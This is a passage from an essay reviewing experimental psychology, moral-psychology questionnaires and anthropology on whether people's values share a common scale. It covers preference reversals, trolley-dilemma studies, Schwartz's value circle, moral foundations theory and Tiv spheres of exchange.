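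Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test on 1,182 Dutch adults. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed with each decision. The average score was about 0.88, which means that budgets would have to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove the contradictions. People with higher scores tended to be wealthier, which suggests that at least some of the contradictions were mistakes rather than signs of complicated preferences.

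These results support the sufficiency claim only if sufficiency means reproducing choices. They don't help identify types of value. The two men who avoid pork for different reasons could both get a perfect score, and a careless shopper could get a low score when choosing only between apples and oranges. Choi and colleagues' experiment didn't compare different kinds of goods, since both accounts paid in money.

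### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a contradiction that is harder to attribute to carelessness. Suppose one gamble offers a 90 percent chance of $10 and another offers a 30 percent chance of $30, so both pay $9 on average. Many people choose the first gamble, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, many of the same people put a higher price on the second.

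Suppose a woman would sell the first gamble for $8.50 and the second for $11. She values the second more by this measure, so she should choose it, but she chooses the first. This is a *preference reversal*, and changing the shape of her utility function can't remove it, because one function has to rank the two gambles in the same order however someone asks. A likely explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they name a price, and to the chance of winning when they choose.

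Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them, instead of looking up a value they already have. Hayden and Niv take this as further evidence against a stored scale. Constructed preferences would also explain why different ways of measuring a preference give different answers. On this account, the working mother may have no exchange rate between pay and Sundays until a job offer makes her think about it, and the offer's wording may affect the rate she arrives at.

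Adding an option can have a similar effect. Suppose employers are evenly split between Ann, who is pleasant but has a weak work ethic, and Ben, who has a strong work ethic but is unpleasant. Then Sue, who is very similar to Ann, applies. In experiments with choices like this, about half still choose Ben, while many of Ann's supporters switch to Sue. So more employers now choose Ben than Ann, although neither candidate has changed.

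Walasek and Brown's *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that such shifts are hard to understand if people have a common currency, because it would fix the rate at which they trade one quality for another. Sripada answers with a model in which an employer's attention moves between the two qualities. Ben gains support when attention is on work ethic. Ann and Sue both gain when it is on personality, and chance decides whether Ann or Sue gets ahead. The employer adds up the support on one scale, yet Ben's lead over Ann still depends on whether Sue has applied.

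Sripada's model shows that a common scale in the brain is compatible with these shifts, and he agrees that they defeat standard expected utility theory. The shifts also limit what a brain scan could add. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) points out that value signals in the brain depend on expectations, reference points and emotions. A scan of the woman with the two gambles might show one value while she was choosing and another while she was naming a price, with no way to tell which was her real preference.

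None of these experiments compares one type of value with another. They show that people make mistakes, misjudge probabilities and respond to how a question is worded, and people can do all this when only money is at stake. For such results to support Miller, the mistakes would have to vary with the type of value. Tanner and Medin's experiment gives one sign that they do, since changes of wording didn't sway the people with strong protected values. Berns and colleagues' participants also rarely changed their answers on sacred items months later, which is hard to explain if people construct all their preferences on the spot.

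## Whether ordinary moral judgment follows outcomes

Gambles for money can test expected utility theory but not consequentialism, the other theory Miller asked about. Psychologists test whether consequentialism describes people's moral judgments by keeping the results of an act the same and changing something else, such as how a death comes about. If people judged acts only by their results, their judgments wouldn't change.

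### One death to save five

Most of these experiments compare the *footbridge* case, in which a bystander can save the five workers by pushing a large man into the path of the runaway trolley, with two other cases. In the *switch* case, he can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *loop* case, the side track leads back toward the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the person on that track and stops. In all three cases, one person dies if the bystander acts and five die if he does nothing.

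*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged across countries, 81 percent thought the bystander should act in the switch case, 72 percent in the loop case and 51 percent in the footbridge case. Approval of the three cases followed the same order in every country, although Americans approved of the sacrifice much more often than Chinese or Japanese participants did.

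These percentages don't measure national opinion, because the visitors chose to take part. Of the 20,000 or so who described themselves, about three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32 and three-quarters had a college education. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* (Caviola and Greene, 2024) describes an experiment in which 31 percent approved of pushing the man, but 59 percent approved of hitting a switch that dropped him through a trap door. His body stops the trolley either way, so the difference seems to come from the physical force of the push.

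*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested for this effect in 45 countries. The researchers recruited 27,502 people but left 80.6 percent out of the main analysis, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. Among the 1,569 people in the main test, physical force lowered the act's acceptability by 0.85 points on a nine-point scale in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern countries and 0.59 in Western ones. The effect remained when the researchers included people who knew the dilemmas. In Western countries, force also mattered more when the death was a means of saving the five than when it was a side effect. The evidence for this was inconclusive in Eastern countries, and in Southern countries it depended on whom the researchers excluded.

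Ordinary moral judgment still partly follows outcomes. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* (2015) reports that people were more willing to act when more lives were at stake, in both the standard and footbridge versions of the trolley problem.

A utility function that counts only deaths can't reproduce these verdicts, because it assigns −1 to acting and −5 to doing nothing in every case. A function that also includes a penalty for pushing, like the earlier one for breaking a promise, can reproduce them, but it doesn't explain why killing a man with one's hands should carry a larger penalty than killing him with a trap door.

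Awad and colleagues attribute the shared order of the three cases to basic cognitive processes, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no supporting evidence. Awad and colleagues explain the differences between countries by how easily people can make new friends. Approval of the sacrifice was higher where this was easier, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. Earlier research found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, so holding that opinion may be riskier where friends are hard to replace. This explanation fits Stigler and Becker's approach, since it appeals to different circumstances instead of different tastes. But the pattern came mostly from the Asian countries, and a correlation between countries can have many causes.

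### Causing harm and allowing it

Refusing to push the man also means doing nothing, so a refusal could express either an objection to killing or a general reluctance to interfere. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews research that uses a model to separately estimate people's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and preference for inaction.

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. In a pair of stories, a tennis player either recommends a poisonous dish to his opponent or merely lets him eat it. People judge the player more harshly when he recommends the dish, even though he knowingly chooses the same result in both stories.

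Omission bias also affects some parents' decisions about vaccines. Suppose a disease would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that prevents it would kill 5 in 10,000. Vaccination halves the risk, but Caviola and Greene point out that some parents expect to feel worse if the vaccine harms their child than if the disease does. If guilt makes a death from the vaccine two and a half times as bad for them, vaccinating scores −12.5 and not vaccinating scores −10, so they refuse. A utility function helps explain this choice because the parents are trying to avoid guilt. That explanation doesn't apply to the verdict on the tennis players, since a reader won't feel guilty whichever story is true.

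People also favor their families, friends and compatriots. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which people facing sacrificial dilemmas were more likely to save relatives than strangers. It also reports that the median donation to charity in Britain was £168 a year when the median salary was about £27,000. Many effective altruists pledge at least 10 percent of their income, which on that salary would be about £2,700, or 16 times the median donation. People may think they should give more than they do, so donations alone don't show their moral judgments. However, Caviola and Greene report that people regard large sacrifices for distant strangers as admirable but optional, whereas utilitarianism requires them.

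A utility function can reproduce partiality by giving a mother's own child extra weight, but the ranking then differs from person to person, like Abe's ranking of promises. Whether she identifies with all of humanity may help predict that weight, since *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) reports that people who do make less of a moral distinction between those close to them and those far away.

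### Helping everyone and harming a few

Someone who approves of pushing the man gives a utilitarian answer but may not think like a utilitarian about anything else. Kahane and colleagues therefore developed the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, in which people rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Five measure *impartial beneficence*, the belief that people should promote everyone's good equally, even if they must sacrifice a lot themselves. One is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four measure acceptance of *instrumental harm*, which is harming some people for the greater good. One is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds.

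Classical utilitarians have to accept both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, because both follow from maximizing total wellbeing. In ordinary people the two are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04 among 960 Americans recruited online and 0.14 in a second sample of 282. Even a correlation of 0.14 means that one score accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in the other. In the second sample, 117 people scored high on impartial beneficence and 97 on instrumental harm. If the two were unrelated, about 40 people (117 × 97/282) would have scored high on both, compared with the 50 who did.

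The two parts also go with different characteristics. The table gives their correlations in the second sample.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a plain statement of utilitarianism | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Concern for others' feelings | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Share of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |

People who feel more concern for others are more willing to make sacrifices for strangers but less willing to harm anyone for the greater good. If the two scores measured a single utilitarian trait, they should rise together and relate to concern for others in the same way. Someone who approves of pushing the man may be thinking of the five workers or may just not mind the killing much.

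The separation may be less complete than these figures suggest. Kahane and colleagues chose statements that clustered together, which could make the two clusters look more distinct than they are. They also found, to their surprise, that people high in impartial beneficence were somewhat more willing to approve the sacrifice in trolley-style dilemmas.

Among 81 philosophers and graduate students in ethics, by contrast, the correlation between the two parts was 0.75. Kahane and colleagues recruited them partly from institutes that lean toward or against utilitarianism, which probably raised the correlation. The result still suggests that the two attitudes go together in people who have studied the theory and accepted or rejected it as a whole. The effective altruists whom Law and colleagues surveyed also differed noticeably from the public on both.

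Only 5 percent of the first sample and 4 percent of the second averaged 5 or more on the whole scale. Classical utilitarianism therefore doesn't match most people's stated moral views. A low score doesn't rule out other forms of consequentialism, such as one that also counts fairness, but people's approval of pushing the man isn't evidence for those forms.

### Values attached to actions

The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the trolley verdicts with a *dual-process theory*. An automatic emotional reaction makes pushing the man seem wrong, while slower, deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits favors saving the five. The switch case provokes a weaker emotional reaction, so people usually follow their reasoning.

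Some of the best evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region whose activity often tracks value in brain scans. These patients can have normal general intelligence but struggle to use emotional reactions in their decisions, and several studies have found them more willing to approve of sacrifices like the one in the footbridge case. Healthy people also give more utilitarian answers when using a foreign language, which seems to dampen their emotions.

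The evidence that deliberate reasoning produces the utilitarian answers is weaker. Kahane and colleagues found no relation between enjoying effortful thought and approving of the sacrifice, although they caution that enjoying such thought is only one measure of how much people reason. The patients' answers are also ambiguous, because a person without a strong aversion to pushing someone might approve with very little thought about the greater good.

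Greene's colleague Fiery Cushman described the division more precisely in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013). On his account, one process assigns value to actions and the other to outcomes. The first is *model-free*, which means that it stores how well an action has turned out before without representing why. A simple version updates the stored value V after each result r:

new V = V + a(r − V)

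where a is the speed of learning. Suppose a boy starts with V = 0 for shoving people, learns at a speed of 0.5, and gets a result of −8 each time because somebody cries and he gets into trouble. After three shoves, the value falls to −4, then −6, then −7. Years later, on the footbridge, shoving still has a value of −7 for him, even though this time it would save five people. The second process is *model-based*. It predicts what each act would cause now, and finds that pushing the man would leave four more people alive.

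An earlier experiment by Cushman and colleagues, *Simulating Murder* (2012), supports the idea that people dislike violent actions themselves. Participants performed pretend attacks, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. They knew nobody would get hurt, but they showed stronger bodily signs of stress than people who watched someone else do the same. The account may also help explain omission bias, since standing still is too ordinary an action to acquire a bad association.

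We could include the stored value in a utility function as a penalty for shoving, but the penalty is left over from results the boy experienced years ago and isn't a preference about what will happen now. Knowing where it came from improves prediction. A penalty acquired through repeated experience should persist for a while after he learns that shoving will help, whereas one that reflected only the expected harm should disappear immediately.

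### "What if everyone did that?"

Some moral judgments depend on outcomes that never happen. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues told people about a lake where a powerful new fishing hook has become available. The fish will survive if only a few people use it but die out if many do. One man uses the hook, and his fishing alone does no harm. People judged him more harshly when many others wanted to use it than when few did. Children answered similarly.

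To explain this, Levine and colleagues propose that people imagine what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the hook felt free to do so. If the lake can support five such hooks, the imagined result is harmless when two people want one and disastrous when 20 do. The actual outcome can't explain these judgments, because the fish survive in both versions, and neither can a fixed rule against the hook, because the verdict depends on how many people are interested.

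This gives the sufficiency claim some support, since people do seem to evaluate outcomes here. But they evaluate an imagined outcome and use it to judge an act that won't bring it about. A utility function could match their judgments by treating "using the hook while 19 others want to" as a separate outcome, as with the last apple. To assign that outcome a number for a new lake, though, an observer would first have to ask what would happen if everyone used the hook there.

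In a later paper, *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Cushman and two others fit these ways of judging into one theory. *Contractualism* is the view that an act is right if it fits what the people affected would agree to. On this theory, people use shortcuts because actual negotiation takes too long. They may add up harms and benefits, follow a familiar rule or ask what would happen if everyone did the same.

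Suppose a man's ladder is locked in his neighbor's shed while she is away. Getting it today is worth $300 to him, and breaking in would do $200 of damage. Breaking in would produce a net gain of $100, but she would be unlikely to agree to it if she had to bear the damage herself. If he leaves her $250, she might well agree. The payment only moves money between them, so the net gain is still $100. A theory based on agreement can explain why the payment matters, but a function that adds up everyone's gains and losses can't.

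We could build a function that also includes who bears the loss and whether she is compensated, and it would reproduce both verdicts. The contractualist theory uses utilities too, because the man has to estimate what his neighbor would gain or lose before he can guess what she would accept. It therefore supports part of the expected-utility approach, but not the idea that people simply choose the largest total. The theory covers so much that it is hard to test as a whole. Unless researchers can predict which shortcut people will use, it could explain almost any verdict afterward.

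### Biases and rules of thumb

Utilitarians can reasonably reply that people's judgments may be mistaken, rather than the theory. Caviola and Greene compare moral intuitions with people's first answers to a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who do better on such puzzles also tend to give more utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas, though Caviola and Greene don't claim this proves utilitarianism right.

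They argue that many moral intuitions depend on things that hardly anyone considers morally important. If a desperate friend phoned from the footbridge for advice, you wouldn't ask whether he would have to push the man with his hands or could open a trap door. Saving 1,000 lives also often feels about the same to people as saving 10. Evolution may have made people favor their relatives because this helped to spread their genes, which isn't a moral reason for favoring them.

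Even an intuition that gives the wrong answer in a thought experiment may be useful in everyday life. An aversion to pushing people off bridges nearly always prevents harm, and someone who felt free to calculate the consequences each time would make dangerous mistakes. Railton and Pettit made a similar point about love and friendship. On this view, common moral rules are good guides to the best outcome, and following them is a mistake only in the rare cases where breaking them would do more good.

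The footbridge experiment roughly tests the first part of this reply. Sixty-nine percent didn't approve of pushing the man, and 41 percent didn't approve of using the trap door. If physical force is morally irrelevant, a bias explains the difference of 28 percentage points. But it doesn't explain why 41 percent didn't approve even of the trap door. Many of them may object to using a man's body to stop a trolley, and many philosophers think that using someone this way matters morally. Evolution doesn't settle the question either, since it presumably also shaped people's concern for happiness and suffering, which utilitarians rely on.

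The claim about rules of thumb is plausible as advice, but less so as an account of what people think. Someone who avoids a road because it is usually icy will take it when she learns it is clear. Similarly, if people objected to pushing the man only because violence usually makes things worse, they should approve once they accept that it would make things better here, but many still object. They may be following a rule that exists because it usually does good, but they don't treat it only as a means to good results.

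Anyone who gives this reply grants that ordinary moral judgments do not always follow outcomes, whether or not the reply succeeds as a defense of utilitarianism. The correct answer to the puzzle is 5 cents, but a psychologist predicting people's answers should expect many to say 10. Similarly, an account of people's moral judgments has to include physical force, omissions, family ties and what would happen if everyone did the same, even if none of these should count.

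A defender of the sufficiency claim could limit it to the values people would hold after careful reflection, and some evidence supports this move. People become more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save five when researchers ask them to reason as if they didn't know who they would be, as in Harsanyi's argument. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people in the footbridge case has a 1 in 6 chance of dying if the bystander pushes and a 5 in 6 chance if he doesn't. Some people also prefer a world of 1,000 perfectly happy people to one of 100,000 who are half as happy, although the second contains 50 times as much happiness. Caviola and Greene report that people focus less on average happiness and more on the total when they think more carefully.

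But philosophers have reflected on these questions for years without converging on utilitarianism. In Kahane and colleagues' sample, 36 described themselves as some kind of consequentialist and 22 as deontologists. These numbers don't show how common each view is among philosophers, because of how Kahane and colleagues recruited participants. Those who had spent longer in philosophy didn't score significantly higher on the Oxford scale, which is more telling.

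## How psychologists classify values

Trolley experiments vary only one or two features of an act at a time. Other psychologists have tried to list everything people value, and their lists are the closest psychology has come to Miller's value types. They usually give people a questionnaire and look for answers that tend to occur together. If people who praise obedience to parents also tend to praise respect for authority, both answers may come from the same underlying concern.

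The standard method is *factor analysis*, which treats each answer as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities called factors:

answer = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + λₙFₙ + error

Each F is the strength of one concern in a particular person. Each λ, or *loading*, is how much the answer depends on that concern. Researchers can let a computer look for the factors, or they can decide in advance which answers should belong together and test how well the data fit that grouping. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, is 1 for a perfect match, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

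### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives. In 1992 he proposed ten of them: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for the people one is close to, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. Everything Miller's working mother cares about fits on this list. Croissants come under hedonism, promotions under achievement, Mass under tradition, and her baby's safety under benevolence or security.

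Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Adjacent values, such as achievement and power, serve similar goals, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who pursues power over other people will find it hard to be benevolent. In his first questionnaire, people rated the importance of more than 50 specific values. In a later one, respondents read descriptions of imaginary people and say how similar each person is to them.

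Early tests of the circle used *multidimensional scaling*, which places strongly correlated values close together on a map. In samples from 40 countries, the ten values appeared in a roughly circular order. But *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) points out that researchers had to judge these maps by eye, and that the method is biased toward showing circles.

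A stricter test predicts the correlation between two values from the angle θ between them. In the simplest version,

correlation = a + b cos θ

where a and b add up to 1. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, values 60 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.7, values 90 degrees apart 0.4, and opposite values −0.2. But if a is larger than b, even opposite values have a positive correlation. A circle alone therefore doesn't prove that opposite values conflict.

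*Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis* reports the first statistical test of this kind, using data from 10,857 people in 27 countries. The test supported the ten values and a modified version of the circle. Steinmetz and colleagues object that pooling the samples could have hidden differences between cultures. They collected 318 correlation tables, covering 251,239 people, and sorted them by pattern into eight groups. Only three of the groups fit the circle well. Just eight of the 318 tables came from sub-Saharan Africa.

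In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. For example, they split self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action. Data from 6,059 people in 10 countries supported the finer division. With shorter questionnaires, researchers often can't separate even the original ten values. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes studies in which researchers could distinguish only seven values in European survey data from 21 questions.

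Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the circle outside the West in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025). They note that five of six earlier Chinese samples fit it rather poorly, although a later study of 10,652 students supported it. They gave 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values, to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. The order of the values was broadly as Schwartz predicted, but some were out of place. Participants cared most about the safety and stability of society and least about power. About 70 percent of those who gave their age and sex were 20 or younger, so the results describe young people better than the country as a whole.

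In Schwartz's theory the circle of values is a continuum, like a color wheel, and researchers can divide it more or less finely, so he doesn't claim that either ten or 19 is the true number of values. This makes it awkward to use his list as a list of value types, because Miller needs types that differ in how they work, and two neighbors on the circle may differ only slightly in what they are about.

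### From five moral foundations to six

The five sources of moral intuition in ozymandias's account of effective altruism come from *moral foundations theory*, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, cultures build their moralities on a few widely shared intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A concern counts as a foundation if people in many cultures share it, often judge others by it and react to it automatically. There should also be evidence that people are born prepared to learn it, and an evolutionary explanation of why they are.

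Five factors fit the answers to the original 30-question questionnaire better than one or two did, but the fit was usually below the accepted standard and often worse outside the West, including in Iran and Pakistan. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports a more favorable result from 30 societies, although the factor loadings differed between Western and other cultures.

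Atari, Haidt and colleagues replaced the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), where "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards for effort or merit). Starting with 116 statements, they tested successive versions in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave 50 statements to 3,902 people in 19 other countries and kept 36, six for each foundation. The table paraphrases the statement with the highest loading on each foundation.

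| Foundation | Statement | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Care | We should care for anyone in emotional pain | 0.74 |
| Equality | The world would be better if everyone earned the same | 0.88 |
| Proportionality | Harder workers should end up with more money | 0.72 |
| Loyalty | Disloyalty to one's country upsets me | 0.83 |
| Authority | Children should learn to respect authority | 0.59 |
| Purity | Chastity is an important virtue | 0.84 |

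Some other statements fit their intended categories badly. The statement that the body is like a temple loaded only 0.21 on purity but 0.37 on authority. The statement that a sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty to each other loaded 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority.

Atari and colleagues conclude that the six-part structure holds in all 19 countries. A flexible model of the combined data had a fit index of 0.979, but a stricter comparison across countries scored 0.896, just below the usual minimum. The researchers had discarded 14 statements that belonged to more than one foundation. This is normal when designing a questionnaire, but it makes the foundations look more separate than they may be in people's minds.

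Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality has better support. Scores for the two had an average correlation of only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Someone's support for higher pay for hard workers is therefore a weak predictor of whether they want incomes to be more equal.

Purity was the hardest foundation to compare across countries. Atari and colleagues tested whether people with the same underlying concern give the same answers wherever they live. For purity, 39.5 percent of the relevant statistical parameters differed between countries, above the 25 percent they considered acceptable. Most of these differences came from Argentina and Chile. Purity scores also varied with religion, averaging 3.94 out of 5 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion, but these gaps are uncertain because the scores may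 not be comparable across countries.

Egyptians scored higher than Japanese participants on all six foundations, by between 1.2 and 1.8 points. They may care more about all moral concerns, or they may tend to choose higher numbers on any questionnaire, as some people do. Either could help explain why all six foundations clustered in 16 of the 19 countries. In American data from the old questionnaire, care and fairness formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority and purity formed another. Atari and colleagues now think this division is peculiar to Western societies.

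The participants had enough education to complete an online survey, and none came from small traditional communities. The new questionnaire accounted for an average of 37 percent of the variation in 30 other scores, compared with 30 percent for the old one. Those scores also came from questionnaires, on subjects such as politics, empathy and religion. The foundations therefore predict people's stated attitudes well, but this comparison didn't test whether the foundations explain what people do.

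### Seven kinds of cooperation

*Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) starts from a different theory, that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It uses game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's result depends on what others do, to distinguish seven solutions: helping family, supporting one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property.

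One part of the questionnaire asks people how relevant considerations such as protecting one's family are to deciding what is right, and the other asks whether they agree with particular moral statements. Over four studies, Curry and colleagues found support for their seven factors but not for the original five moral foundations. However, *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* notes that in the original questionnaire, the relevance part fit well, but the moral statements and the two parts combined did not. People may agree on which topics belong together without judging them by separate standards.

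Deriving the list from a theory makes it less arbitrary, but the list leaves out purity, which Atari and colleagues consider a serious omission. The pork taboo would have to be classified as something else, perhaps loyalty to a religious community or deference to God. A factor can emerge only if someone has written questions about it, so a questionnaire without questions about purity can't show that purity doesn't matter.

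### Harm without a victim

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think that all these concerns are about harm. In their theory of *dyadic morality*, people compare an act with a mental template in which someone intentionally hurts a vulnerable victim. The more closely the act matches, the more immoral it seems. On this view, people who disagree about sex or patriotism make the same kind of moral judgment but see harm in different places. For example, a man who condemns flag burning may believe that it weakens his country.

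In 2014 Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward asked people about offensive acts with no obvious victim. People saw victims even when they had to answer quickly. This suggests that they didn't invent the victims afterward to justify condemning the acts, which should have taken longer. Schein and Gray later found that harm was the kind of wrong that came to mind most easily for both liberals and conservatives.

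Defenders of several foundations point to harmless acts that people still condemn. In 1993 Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories such as one about a woman cleaning her toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities generally saw such acts as matters of convention or taste. Most other participants thought they were morally wrong. How much an act bothered these participants predicted their verdicts better than how harmful they thought it was.

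Atari and colleagues add a case from Richard Shweder's research in India, where Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. They also complain that the theories that reduce morality to one thing were devised by Western researchers working in Western societies, and don't explain why humans should have only one morality. The complaint is a good reason to test the harm theory outside the West, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

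The harmless examples also don't refute the theory as easily as they seem to. If a Brahmin believes that eating meat will hurt his father's soul, he doesn't see the act as harmless. But if "harm" can include damage to souls, nations and traditions, the theory risks fitting every verdict, as a utility function can if each act counts as a new outcome. To avoid this, researchers would have to change how much harm people think an act does, keep everything else about the act the same, and see whether their verdicts change.

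Even if Gray and Schein are right, their theory does little to support consequentialism, because comparing an act with a typical wrong is different from adding up its results. In the footbridge case, pushing the man resembles a typical wrong more than letting the trolley run on does, even though pushing him leaves four more people alive.

### Many factors and one scale

None of these questionnaires can show that a person's values lack a common scale. Factor analysis depends on differences *between* people. Imagine a town where everyone judges acts by the same formula:

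wrongness = h × harm + d × disobedience

The weights h and d vary from person to person. Four residents judge two acts that each involve one unit of harm and two that each involve one unit of disobedience.

| | h | d | Kicking a dog | Insulting a stranger | Ignoring a parent | Defying a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Omar | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Paul | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
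| Rosa | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two harmful acts have a correlation of 1 with each other, and so do the two disobedient ones. The correlation between a harmful act and a disobedient one is zero. Factor analysis would find two separate factors, yet everyone weighs harm against disobedience on a single scale. Nina, for example, thinks one unit of harm is as bad as three units of disobedience.

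Factor analysis can also combine distinct values into one factor. Larger people tend to have larger hearts and livers, so a factor analysis of organ sizes could find a single factor for two organs with different functions. And if everyone cared equally about their children, that value would produce no factor, however important it was.

Schwartz's theory assumes that people weigh their values against each other. To show which values have priority, researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. Someone who rates everything 5 therefore gets the same scores as someone who rates everything 2. Each person's ten adjusted scores add up to zero, so some can be high only if others are low. If all ten vary equally, the average correlation between two different values has to be −1/9, whatever people care about. Part of the apparent conflict between values therefore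 comes from the arithmetic, although the circle of values also appears in unadjusted ratings.

Other researchers have looked for the circle within individuals, using five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. They placed people and values on one map, with each person nearest to the values they rated most important. The values again formed a circle, and the map represented most individuals well. This is better evidence about individual minds than correlations across a population. It also fits the sufficiency claim fairly well, since each person's position determines a single ranking of all ten values. But a ranking by importance doesn't show how much of one value a person would give up for another.

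To show that values run on separate mechanisms, researchers need an experiment in which the same change affects one type of value and not another. In 2011 the psychologists Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe compared deliberate and accidental wrongs. People largely excused someone who had hurt another person by accident, but intention mattered less when someone had broken a taboo on incest or forbidden food. A single scale of wrongness could still represent these verdicts, but an observer would need to know the type of wrong to predict how much an innocent mistake excuses it. Gray and his colleagues have objected that stories about purity are often stranger and less serious than stories about harm, so researchers need to match the stories for strangeness and seriousness before attributing the difference to purity.

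Whether a person can weigh different types of value on one scale is a separate question, and testing it requires having people make trades. If Nina would accept two units of disloyalty to avoid one of impurity, and three units of unfairness to avoid one of disloyalty, she should accept six units of unfairness to avoid one of impurity. Large, repeated departures from six would be evidence against a common scale if they exceeded the errors she makes when trading within a single type. None of the three questionnaires includes such trades. Jesse Graham and Haidt's Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale comes closer, since people state how much money they would want for violating each foundation and can refuse any amount. Someone who names a price for both a disloyal act and an impure one has put the two on a single scale, at least hypothetically.

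## What anthropologists have found about values and exchange

Nina's trades between unfairness and impurity are hypothetical, and so are the prices people name on a questionnaire. Anthropologists live among the people they study and see which trades those people make, admire and refuse. The best-known case is the Tiv, a farming people of central Nigeria, whom Paul and Laura Bohannan studied in the mid-twentieth century.

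### Chickens, cows and wives

Before the British colonized them around 1900, the Tiv divided the things they exchanged into three ranked groups, which anthropologists call *spheres of exchange*. The lowest sphere contained food, chickens, goats, pots and tools, which women mostly sold at local markets. The second contained prestige goods, such as cattle, horses, slaves, white cloth, magic and brass rods. The highest contained rights in people, above all women. A man was supposed to get a wife by giving a sister or another female relative in exchange.

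As Röschenthaler (2010) explains in *Tauschsphären*, Paul Bohannan distinguished morally neutral exchanges within a sphere from *conversions* between spheres. Converting upward brought prestige, but converting downward was shameful, and a man would ask his relatives for help before selling a cow to buy food.

In *On social currencies and human economies* (2012), the anthropologist David Graeber describes how upward conversion worked among the Tiv. A man might give food to a neighbor who had run short at a marriage feast, and later ask for brass rods in return. The Tiv said that a man who could turn chickens into cows had a "strong heart." They also suspected such men of being witches who strengthened their hearts by eating human flesh.

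A utility function can easily represent part of this. A man with a full barn gives up yams for a brass rod, and a man with hungry children gives up a cow for yams, because yams are worth more to someone who has few. But a man's prestige depends on what he traded for what. A cow brings him special honor if he started with chickens, and none if he paid in brass rods. An observer can treat these as two outcomes, as with Sen's last apple, but needs to know which goods belong to which sphere, both to do this and to make predictions. The Tiv did not class imported European food with the food at their markets, and nobody could have guessed that from its taste or price.

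### What money changed

Bohannan (1959), in *The Impact of Money on an African Subsistence Economy*, doubted that much of Africa had money in the modern sense before European trade. Brass rods could buy cattle or magic, but people didn't normally use them for yams. Colonial coins could buy anything, so a young man could now sell food, save the coins, buy prestige goods and find a wife without the elders' help. Bohannan thought this destroyed the old system, and the elders complained about it.

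Later anthropologists disputed Bohannan's account. Maurice Bloch and Jonathan Parry argued that young men's access to wages changed Tiv society more than coins did. The Tiv also adapted money to their own customs. When the colonial government banned exchange marriages, some families kept exchanging daughters by arranging two marriages that looked separate, each with its own payment. Even in the 1950s, when land was scarce, no one could buy it from the Tiv.

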